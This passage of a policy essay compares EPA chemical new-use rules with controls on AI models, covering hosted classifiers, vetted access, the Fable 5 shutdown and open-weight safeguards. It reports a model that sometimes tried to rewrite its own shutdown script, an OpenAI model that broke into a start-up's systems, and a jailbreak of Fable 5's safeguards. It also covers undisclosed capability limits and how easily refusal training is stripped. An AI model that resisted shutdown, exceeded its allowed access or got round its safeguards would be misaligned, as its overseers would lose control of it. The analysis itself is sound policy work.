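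In response to the 2020 evaluation, EPA promised a searchable database of consent orders and said it had already made PFAS a priority for inspections. EPA refused to let its enforcement office veto terms that the office's inspectors would have to check, and offered only to consult the office, so the Inspector General left that recommendation unresolved. In June 2026 the federal government sued over PFAS releases from three Chemours plants, including Fayetteville, alleging that the releases are continuing (EPA 2026).

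### How EPA caught SNUR violations

Borealis Compounds makes plastic for wires and cables at a plant in New Jersey with about 140 employees. Between May 2019 and August 2021 it processed a listed chemical at least ten times without filing a notice or giving its workers the required protective equipment and training, according to EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*. EPA learned of this from a February 2022 inspection and information that Borealis supplied around that time. The company neither admitted nor denied the facts.

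Nearly three years after the inspection, EPA announced in *Borealis Compounds, Inc. Will Pay $450,000 to Settle Chemical Reporting Violations* (2025) that Borealis had agreed to pay $450,000. The payment also settled the company's failure to report 12 other chemicals it had imported in bulk, and EPA didn't say how much was for the SNUR violation. Borealis could have avoided that violation without a 90-day wait by protecting and training its workers, because the lack of protection and training made the use a new one.

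A larger case is still pending. On 1 June 2026, EPA (2026) announced a complaint against Wego Chemical Group, a New York importer that it accuses of bringing in hundreds of millions of pounds of chemicals, mostly from China, without proper reports. The allegations include failing to file SNUNs and failing to notify EPA of exports of two SNUR chemicals to Canada. EPA started investigating in May 2021, four months after Wego missed a deadline for reporting its chemicals, but hasn't said what prompted the investigation.

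Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *EPA Files Administrative Complaint against Chemical Supplier for TSCA Violations*, counted 684 violations and calculated a maximum penalty of about $34 million. Nearly all of that penalty is for missing or incomplete reports on chemicals. Their list doesn't give a figure for the missing significant new use notices, so this case may not show the penalty for ignoring a significant new use rule either.

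Section 721.5 requires a supplier that learns of a customer's violation to report it, but EPA's accounts of these cases don't mention any supplier doing so. Inspectors caught Borealis, and journalists and a lawyer brought the GenX and DuPont problems to EPA's attention.

Some violators don't know they are breaking a rule. In *Impact of TSCA CO and SNURs*, a 2025 presentation for people who prepare chemical safety documents, Mayo Bean explained that suppliers should generally tell customers about restrictions, "but that doesn't always happen!" The public version of EPA's chemical inventory marks substances under a final SNUR with the letter S, but a buyer who knows a chemical only by its brand name may not find it there.

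### Lawful ways around a rule

A company can often avoid a SNUR legally, because EPA's general SNUR regulations exempt several activities and each rule covers only the substance it names.

The research exemption lets companies find out, without telling EPA, whether a use is worth the cost of a notice. As a result, EPA can't count how many companies rely on the exemption or easily check whether a "trial" has turned into production.

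The regulations also exempt a company that makes or processes the chemical only as an impurity, an unwanted trace in another product. They exempt by-products too, if their only users burn them as fuel, dispose of them as waste or extract other chemicals from them. These exemptions make sense because almost any chemical process produces small amounts of unwanted substances. But GenX pollutes a river whether a company made it deliberately or by accident, and in Fayetteville accidental GenX seems to have been the bigger problem.

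The exemption for finished articles is a bigger gap. A furniture company that applies a listed coating to chairs in Ohio has to follow the SNUR, but it usually doesn't if it has the chairs coated in Vietnam and imports them. EPA can remove this exemption, and did so in its 2020 PFAS rule for imported goods with certain long-chain PFAS in a surface coating. Since 2016, Congress has required EPA to first find that people's potential exposure to the chemical through the article justifies requiring notice.

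A company can also switch to a close substitute. If the substitute is already on EPA's inventory and has no SNUR, the company can start at once. Otherwise it has to file a premanufacture notice, which takes at least as long as a SNUN. DuPont filed one for GenX, a substitute for PFOA. Cytonix, which made a short-chain replacement for a long-chain PFAS, didn't file one. It said it had mistakenly believed that its chemical was on the inventory, and it agreed to pay $190,525, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

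It can be hard to say what counts as the same substance, as with carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes of carbon that strengthen plastics and conduct electricity. EPA's *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rule* (2011) covers only the material in one company's premanufacture notice. Tubes from different factories can differ in length, width and number of walls, but the field has no settled naming system, so EPA's inventory lists them under generic names such as "carbon nanotube". Another manufacturer can't tell from the name whether the rule covers its own tubes. AI developers face a similar problem in deciding whether a heavily fine-tuned model is still the model that a rule names.

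### Whether it pays to file

Suppose a large company wants to begin a listed use that EPA would approve without costly conditions. How much does it gain by not asking? The following assumptions are invented, except where a source is given:

- The new use would earn $200,000 a year in profit.
- EPA would take 18 months to decide, about the middle of the range for the four notices on the acrylate.
- Preparing and filing the notice costs $45,500, based on EPA's 2026 estimate.
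- A company that doesn't file runs the use for three years, 250 days a year.

Filing would cost the company $300,000 in lost profit and $45,500 in paperwork and fees, so it saves $345,500 by staying quiet.

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The civil maximum is $49,772 per violation, according to the eCFR, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The maximum would be $497,720 if EPA charged the company with ten violations, to match the ten occasions in the Borealis case, and $37.3 million if it charged one for every working day.

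The chance of getting caught is the least certain number. With 200,000 businesses, the 2008 inspection rate would give a chance of about 0.1% over three years. The table also includes 5%, a generous guess for an agency that chooses its targets well.

| Chance of getting caught in three years | Expected penalty for ten violations | Expected penalty for 750 daily violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | About $500 | About $37,000 |
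| 5% | About $25,000 | About $1.9 million |

Only the bottom right figure is larger than the $345,500 that the company saves by not filing. With ten violations, the chance of getting caught would have to reach 69% for filing to be cheaper. With daily violations it would have to reach only about 1%, so the statute allows large enough penalties. EPA is much milder in practice. It settled with Borealis for $450,000, which also covered the unreported chemicals, more than five years after the first unlawful batch. In Wego's case, most of the violations that Bergeson and colleagues counted are one per chemical, not one per day.

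The calculation leaves out several things that favour filing. EPA's penalty policy lets officials add to a fine the money a company gained by breaking the rule. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* lists a penalty of up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $50,000 a day, or both, for knowingly failing to submit a required notice. A manager who would accept a small risk of a fine for the company might not accept a small risk of prison. Customers may also drop a supplier that gets caught, and injured workers may sue it.

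However, the calculation assumes that EPA would allow the use. A company gains much more by not notifying EPA if it expects a refusal or restrictions that would make the use unprofitable, and EPA would most want to hear from such companies.

Faster decisions would greatly reduce the enforcement needed to make filing worthwhile. If EPA decided in 90 days, the company would lose about $50,000 in profit, and the saving from not filing would fall to $95,500. In the ten-violation case, the chance of getting caught would then have to be 19% instead of 69%. Conditions that a company can meet need even less enforcement. If protective equipment and training for Borealis's ten batches would have cost $15,000, a 3% chance of a $497,720 penalty would have made them worth buying.

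The delay matters even more for AI because a new model often replaces an old one within a year. By the end of an 18-month review, the use could be worthless to the user.

### In defence of the system

Most large companies have a routine for following chemical rules, rather than weighing each rule against the chance of a fine as deterrence calculations assume. They employ people to check chemicals against EPA's lists, and they write the restrictions into purchasing systems and safety data sheets. Once this routine is in place, following one more SNUR adds very little work or expense. Because these companies have already decided to comply, EPA can influence them with few inspectors.

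Supporters can also point out that most of the protection comes from the conditions that EPA sets before any enforcement. Even if nobody inspects for compliance with a SNUR, the rule gives honest manufacturers clear instructions and lets EPA charge a violation when something goes wrong. In the GenX case, the company had to meet the 99% capture requirement from the first day of production under the order. EPA staff called the requirement stringent but achievable.

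These are good reasons to think that SNURs change what careful companies do. They are weaker for a small importer with no compliance staff, and nobody has measured each kind of company's share of the market. The Inspector General criticised EPA for a similar problem in how it measured its success. EPA reported to Congress that 100% of the new chemicals introduced in fiscal years 2005 and 2006 posed no unreasonable risk, but it based that figure on risks the companies had reported themselves.

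### Changes since 2025

EPA's *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (January 2025) sets out a common method for calculating TSCA penalties, but it doesn't yet have a chapter for new chemicals and SNURs. Until EPA adds one, officials still use a 1988 policy, amended in 1989 and 1993. The maximum penalty, which normally rises with inflation, stayed the same in 2026. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), explains that the government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025.

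In December 2025, according to Bergeson and colleagues, EPA announced that it was "dramatically expanding" its capacity to investigate imports. It has been working with customs officers at ports and training enforcement staff to detect illegal shipments, which could help with the importers that worried inspectors in 2010. Port checks are a good way to find mislabelled or unlisted substances, but customs officers can't see how a buyer will use a lawful chemical.

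Congress could have changed the incentives in 2026, but it postponed its amendments to TSCA. If it also lets EPA's power to charge fees lapse on 11 December, reviews may get slower, which would increase what a company saves by not filing.

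## Restricting new uses of a model the developer still hosts

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers avoids most of the obstacles that weaken a licence on downloaded weights. Users never hold a copy, so they can't repost it under looser terms or keep an old version. A new restriction applies to every request from the day the host adds it, including requests from people who never read the terms. The host still has to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, which is much harder than adding a restriction.

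### What the host can see

The host receives the user's text and files, the earlier conversation and the model's answer. It also knows which account sent the request and what else that account has asked. When a model runs commands on a user's computer, the results normally go back to the host too, because the model uses them to choose its next step. This helps the host catch misuse that someone has split into harmless-looking requests, because it can read them together. For example, a person might ask which machines on a network are switched on, then which of their software versions have known flaws, then for a short script to test one of those flaws.

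But the host can't see who owns the network, or what the user does with an answer after copying it elsewhere. Often it doesn't know who the user is either. Companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that send requests on their own. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raises this as a complication for any business that has to control access. The host may then see a single account that belongs to a software company and is used by thousands of people.

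### From discovery to block

A host that learns of a dangerous new use can restrict it without asking anyone's permission, in roughly these steps:

1. Reproduce the use, and check whether people could do the same thing with other models.
2. Collect examples of the use, and of innocent requests that look similar.
3. Train a safeguard classifier to tell them apart, or adjust an existing one.
4. Choose what happens to a blocked request. The host can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model.
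5. Install the classifier on the servers, then watch for misuse that gets through and honest work that doesn't.
6. Exempt users who have a good reason, after checking who they are.

Anthropic completed the first five steps for Fable 5 in under three weeks in June 2026, while EPA took more than 21 months to turn the consent order for the detergent surfactant into a rule that bound everyone else.

The first step involves the most judgement. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the level is 0, whatever the other scores.

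The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. EPA doesn't reason this way about a surfactant, which is just as toxic to fish if a competitor sells something similar. The approach makes sense for information, but it requires a host to keep checking what everybody else's models can do.

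### How a safeguard classifier decides

A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI model, separate from the main one, that checks requests and answers. It estimates how closely each one resembles a forbidden category, and the host blocks any that score above a cut-off. Because the two models are separate, the host can replace the classifier without retraining the main model.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

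| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
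| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, reading security logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Security professionals do everything in the second row as part of their work. But a classifier can't check who is asking or what authorisation they have, so Anthropic blocks the whole category.

When the host sets a classifier's cut-off, it has to weigh missed attacks against wrongly blocked harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10 million coding requests a day and that 1,000 come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the host lowers the cut-off so that the classifier catches 99% of the attackers' requests but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will block 990 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones, which is about 10,000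 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks anyway, and says that Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic softened the effect by having an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked requests and by telling users when this happens. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards came on in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They affected biologists more than that figure suggests, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model.

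In more than 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty before the launch, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing, and Anthropic expects people to find some eventually. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the user first.

A host can also restrict a use without telling anyone. Anthropic placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, then backed down the day after the launch when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune). Unlike companies affected by a SNUR, the host's customers may not find out about a restriction until their work gets worse.

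### Records and the 30-day rule

A classifier that checks one request at a time will miss an attack spread over several days, so the host also has to keep records. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on them for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously paid for a service that stored nothing. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

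The rule lasted less than three months in that form. Companies with strict data-protection duties objected, and in September Anthropic began letting some eligible organisations use Fable without retention, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The month before, OpenAI had announced a system meant to detect misuse across many requests without keeping customers' prompts and answers. If such systems work, they will remove much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring, though outsiders can't easily check them.

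Thirty days is long enough to investigate a live attack but far too short to establish when a use began, which a regulator would need to know under the Fifth Circuit's definition of "new".

### Vetted access

Classifiers block honest specialists along with attackers, so both Anthropic and OpenAI now let some users apply for weaker safeguards. Applying is the closest AI equivalent to filing a notice before starting a restricted use.

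Anthropic's access programme began as a closed group. In April 2026 the company found that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could detect and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It offered the model to eleven other companies and organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the purpose as securing the world's most critical software. The company later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic chose the members, with the US government involved, and had no general application process.

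Since 6 October the members have been moving into the top tier of a larger scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Defense Access is for ordinary security work. Individuals can apply for it with a passport or similar document, and may also need to take a live selfie. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. A small testing firm needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

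OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Its two tiers are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and research into new flaws. Individuals can apply only for Blue. A slightly earlier version of OpenAI's rules required them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key.

| | Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Anthropic's three tiers (since October 2026) | OpenAI's Daybreak (November 2026) |
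| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three | Individuals in Blue, organisations in both |
| What the company reviews | The applicant's role in critical software | Identity, type of work and account security; for the upper tiers, also qualifications and authority to run the tests | Identity, security capabilities, intended work, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally |
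| What approval unlocks | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, depending on the tier | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models |
| Serving customers | Not a general purpose of the project | Separate approval for each service or product | Forbidden, apart from a separate partner programme |

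The schemes differ most in how they treat newer models. All of Anthropic's tiers include its latest Mythos model but unlock different activities. OpenAI's tiers also determine which models refuse less. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on GPT-6.2 Sol requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model, requires another approval on top of Red.

OpenAI also keeps the reduced refusals off by default. An approved user has to turn them on for a request, in effect declaring that the request is security work. This proves little, since a dishonest user can do the same. But it limits what a careless employee or a runaway program can do by accident, and it keeps the ordinary safeguards in place for honest users' other requests.

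Anthropic also limits each approved organisation to 75 people in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. Access keys must change at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest tier must stop using fixed keys, because anyone who steals a key gets the access granted to its verified owner.

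### How far this resembles a SNUN

A penetration tester applying to Anthropic, much like the paint manufacturer applying to EPA, describes the planned work, waits for an answer and accepts conditions. In both cases, the permission covers only the applicant. A security firm approved for its own systems can't use the model on a client's behalf until Anthropic approves that service separately, and the client then gets only finished results that the firm's staff have checked. This controls the supply chain much more tightly than EPA's letters to customers do.

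A SNUN can take years, while Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks. Anthropic says high demand is slowing its answers on Red Team Access. Refused applicants can apply to Anthropic again after seven days.

Anthropic is quicker partly because its review is easier. EPA works out what a chemical would do in a particular use, while Anthropic mostly checks whether the applicant is a real security team with decent protections of its own, and then unlocks a broad category of work. Anthropic therefore restricts access by user, with a short description of the use attached.

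EPA also has no stake in whether the surfactant sells, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from the users they approve. The companies have good reasons to be careful, since they would suffer if an approved user caused a disaster, but no statute specifies what they must weigh, and they don't have to publish their decisions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes firms becoming "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology. Each company also controls access only to its own models. A manufacturer can't get round EPA's refusal of a SNUN by switching supplier, but a tester whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI or download an open-weight model.

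On the other hand, a host can stop an ongoing use, which EPA can't. A new classifier can overnight block a job that a customer has relied on a model to do for a year, and the customer's only protection is whatever its contract says. OpenAI was gentler when it introduced security keys, giving existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to get one.

Some newer arrangements restrict the use itself. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 behind products that each do one job, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A customer can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it for anything else. This doesn't depend on guessing the customer's intentions, and it is probably the best way yet found to restrict a use of a hosted model. However, an attacker could upload somebody else's software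 and use the list of flaws to attack it. The restriction also gives up most of what makes a general model valuable.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

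At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access.

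Commerce loosened the restriction in two stages. On 26 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable, which shows that officials were less worried about the more dangerous model in known hands than about the safer one in general use. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and users began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

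In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases; CyberScoop reported the figure as 99.9%. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answer may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

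Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It offered officials earlier access to its strongest models and a share of its computing power for testing.

The result closely resembles a consent order, but Commerce had no equivalent of a SNUR to follow it with. The conditions therefore apply to Anthropic but not to a rival whose model can do the same thing. Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

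Mythos 5 kept its limits after the controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still discussing access for its other US and foreign partners with the government. Ordinary customers got indirect access in August through the fixed-purpose products, and vetted defenders could apply for later Mythos models in October. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted security professionals and life scientists. As far as anyone has shown, no public law requires these limits, so Anthropic could in principle drop them, though it would probably receive another letter if it did.

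### The legal instrument

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or take comments first. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither provision is an obvious basis for barring a user such as a Canadian accountant.

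The harder legal question is whether someone who uses a chatbot has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this. Export law covers a "release" of technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States, but a user of a hosted model never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

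Commerce could argue that access to a model eventually transfers the technology, because somebody who sends it enough questions can train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review argues that export rules don't treat people as receiving source code just because they could laboriously reconstruct it from the finished program. The second argument is stronger, though no court appears to have decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, which made the dispute much less urgent.

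### What the order restricted

Commerce was worried about people using Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, but it restricted a group of users rather than that use. A nurse in Manila asking about a rota lost access, although the letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that the order also covered some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The order ended up restricting everyone because a host can quickly sort requests but not people. Anthropic now checks passports, but only for people who apply for access to dangerous abilities.

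The government was eventually satisfied by a restriction on the use, the new classifier. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, says the administration had asked for something like this at the start. In his account, which Rozenshtein describes, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a minor problem. If Sacks is right, export controls were a threat of last resort. Even so, an order to block the technique within a week would have addressed the danger without affecting the nurse.

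The order also did little to limit access to the ability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CyberScoop, which had none, also reported that "by all accounts" the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. A regulator who wants to restrict a new use should therefore first test whether other models can already do it, much as EPA asks whether anyone is already using a chemical in a certain way. That test would have taken an afternoon here.

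Officials could still reasonably have worried that a bypass exposing a trivial ability might expose a serious one after a few more days of effort. Fable 5 had, behind its safeguards, the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. On the evening of 12 June, nobody could be sure what else Amazon's method could unlock. That uncertainty would justify a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline for 18 days, when Anthropic and others could check within hours what the method produced.

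Finally, attack and defence looked alike. Anthropic called the work routine defence, while Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Both descriptions could be honest, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Only the owner's permission separates the two, as in the specimen rule for Marlin 2.

### The dispute over how Washington acted

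Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler neither confirmed nor denied that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Other agencies did not review the letter, because BIS doesn't need their approval for an "is informed" letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications.

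Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it objected to how Commerce did it and wanted a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has some such weakness. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless", and wants Congress to set standards and define a procedure.

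Critics of the policy came from both parties. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. At the hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained of major policy made in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

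Ad hoc action has the advantage of speed. The 90 days the law gives EPA to review a SNUN would be far too long if a model were helping somebody attack a power grid. But speed only justifies letting an agency act before review. The agency could, for example, restrict a model for ten days and then have to present its evidence to a court or an independent panel, where the company could respond. Under the June letter, Anthropic had to negotiate with the agency that had switched off its product, and neither side had to convince anyone else.

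Andrew Bloster of the software-security company Black Duck told ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that security leaders around the world were now wary of relying on a hosted model that could be withdrawn from the market. Some of them may turn to open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn in this way, but that also means nobody can block a dangerous new use.

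In July, after an OpenAI model under test broke into a start-up's systems, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill is the closest proposal in Congress to a statutory shutdown power, but it responds to a model that escaped its operators, not to users who find a new purpose for a model that works as intended.

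### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

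Before taking that step, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts. It can require access to the model through the same kind of connection that customers use, or access to the source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission may also hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding, which Anthropic's promises to Commerce are not.

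The Commission's power to reduce a risk is the closest to a SNUR. The Commission could use it to make a host block a particular use without restricting the model's other uses. But it must first have carried out an evaluation that raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk at EU level, and a jailbreak that eight other models could match would probably not meet that standard. Oddly, the Act doesn't expressly attach that condition to a withdrawal or recall, which would do far more damage. It requires only that any of these measures be necessary and appropriate.

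For a hosted model, a recall would mean switching off access for customers in the EU. This would be much easier than what Anthropic had to do in June, because the host can estimate a user's location from the connection and billing address, but neither shows nationality. Some users would get round the block by disguising their location.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used any of these powers. It could only begin using them on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back. When it does act, each order will bind only one provider, as Commerce's did. If the dangerous use also works on other companies' models, the Commission will have to issue a separate order to each of them.

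## Restricting new uses once the weights are public

The Commerce Department could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in one evening because Anthropic was running the model for all its users. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people run their own copies on machines they own or rent. A regulator who wants to stop a new use then has to work through other companies, such as the websites that store the files and the cloud firms that rent out computers. Most of these companies can see far less of how people use the model than Anthropic could.

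### What the developer gives up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If people started using a model to write convincing fake invoices six months after its release, a company hosting the model could block that use for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model would probably learn about the invoices from a news report. It could publish an improved version, but the old files would still work for anyone who had kept them.

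Also, anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the host's filters. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, to test one of its models. Concordia published the results in November 2026. In the tests, the model sometimes tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the rate as 12% with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

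### How long built-in safeguards last

When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards included are those trained into them. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline a request but leaves intact most of the knowledge it would need to answer. Further training can quickly undo that training. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails trivial to remove from open-weight models.

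Several research groups have tried to make a model's refusals survive further training. In late 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested two of these methods and found that small changes to the test could defeat the protection. People who download a model can try far more kinds of further training than its developers can test before release.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training has worked better. In August 2025 researchers at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of training data, then trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the rest. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject but left their unrelated abilities intact. It also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier methods had.

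The method has several limits. When the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, the models could use it, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web. A determined group could also collect the missing text and train for longer. Filtering works best for subjects that a developer can separate from everything else, such as the handling of particular viruses. Hacking is much harder to remove because a model learns to hack and to fix software from the same code and manuals.

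Developers could instead gather the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model during training and delete that part before release. Igor Shilov and colleagues tried this in December 2025, removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology knowledge took about seven times as much further training as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model. In July 2026 Anthropic called its more recent research on modular training, done with the company AE Studio, a promising way to make open weights safer.

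All of these methods require the developer to predict the danger before release, and often before training. A filter for virus research does not stop a debt collector who discovers that a summarising model writes frightening letters. Built-in safeguards can therefore make some foreseen uses harder, but they are poorly suited to the uses a SNUR is meant to catch, which nobody expected or nobody has begun.

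Developers can at least find out how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that the retrained model still fell short of its closed model o3. Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). How well that reduction survives further training will depend on how they do it.

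### The companies around the copies

Once the weights are public, a rule can still reach several kinds of company that copies, users or money have to pass through, though all three seldom pass through the same company.

| Control point | What it can see | What a rule could require | How people avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
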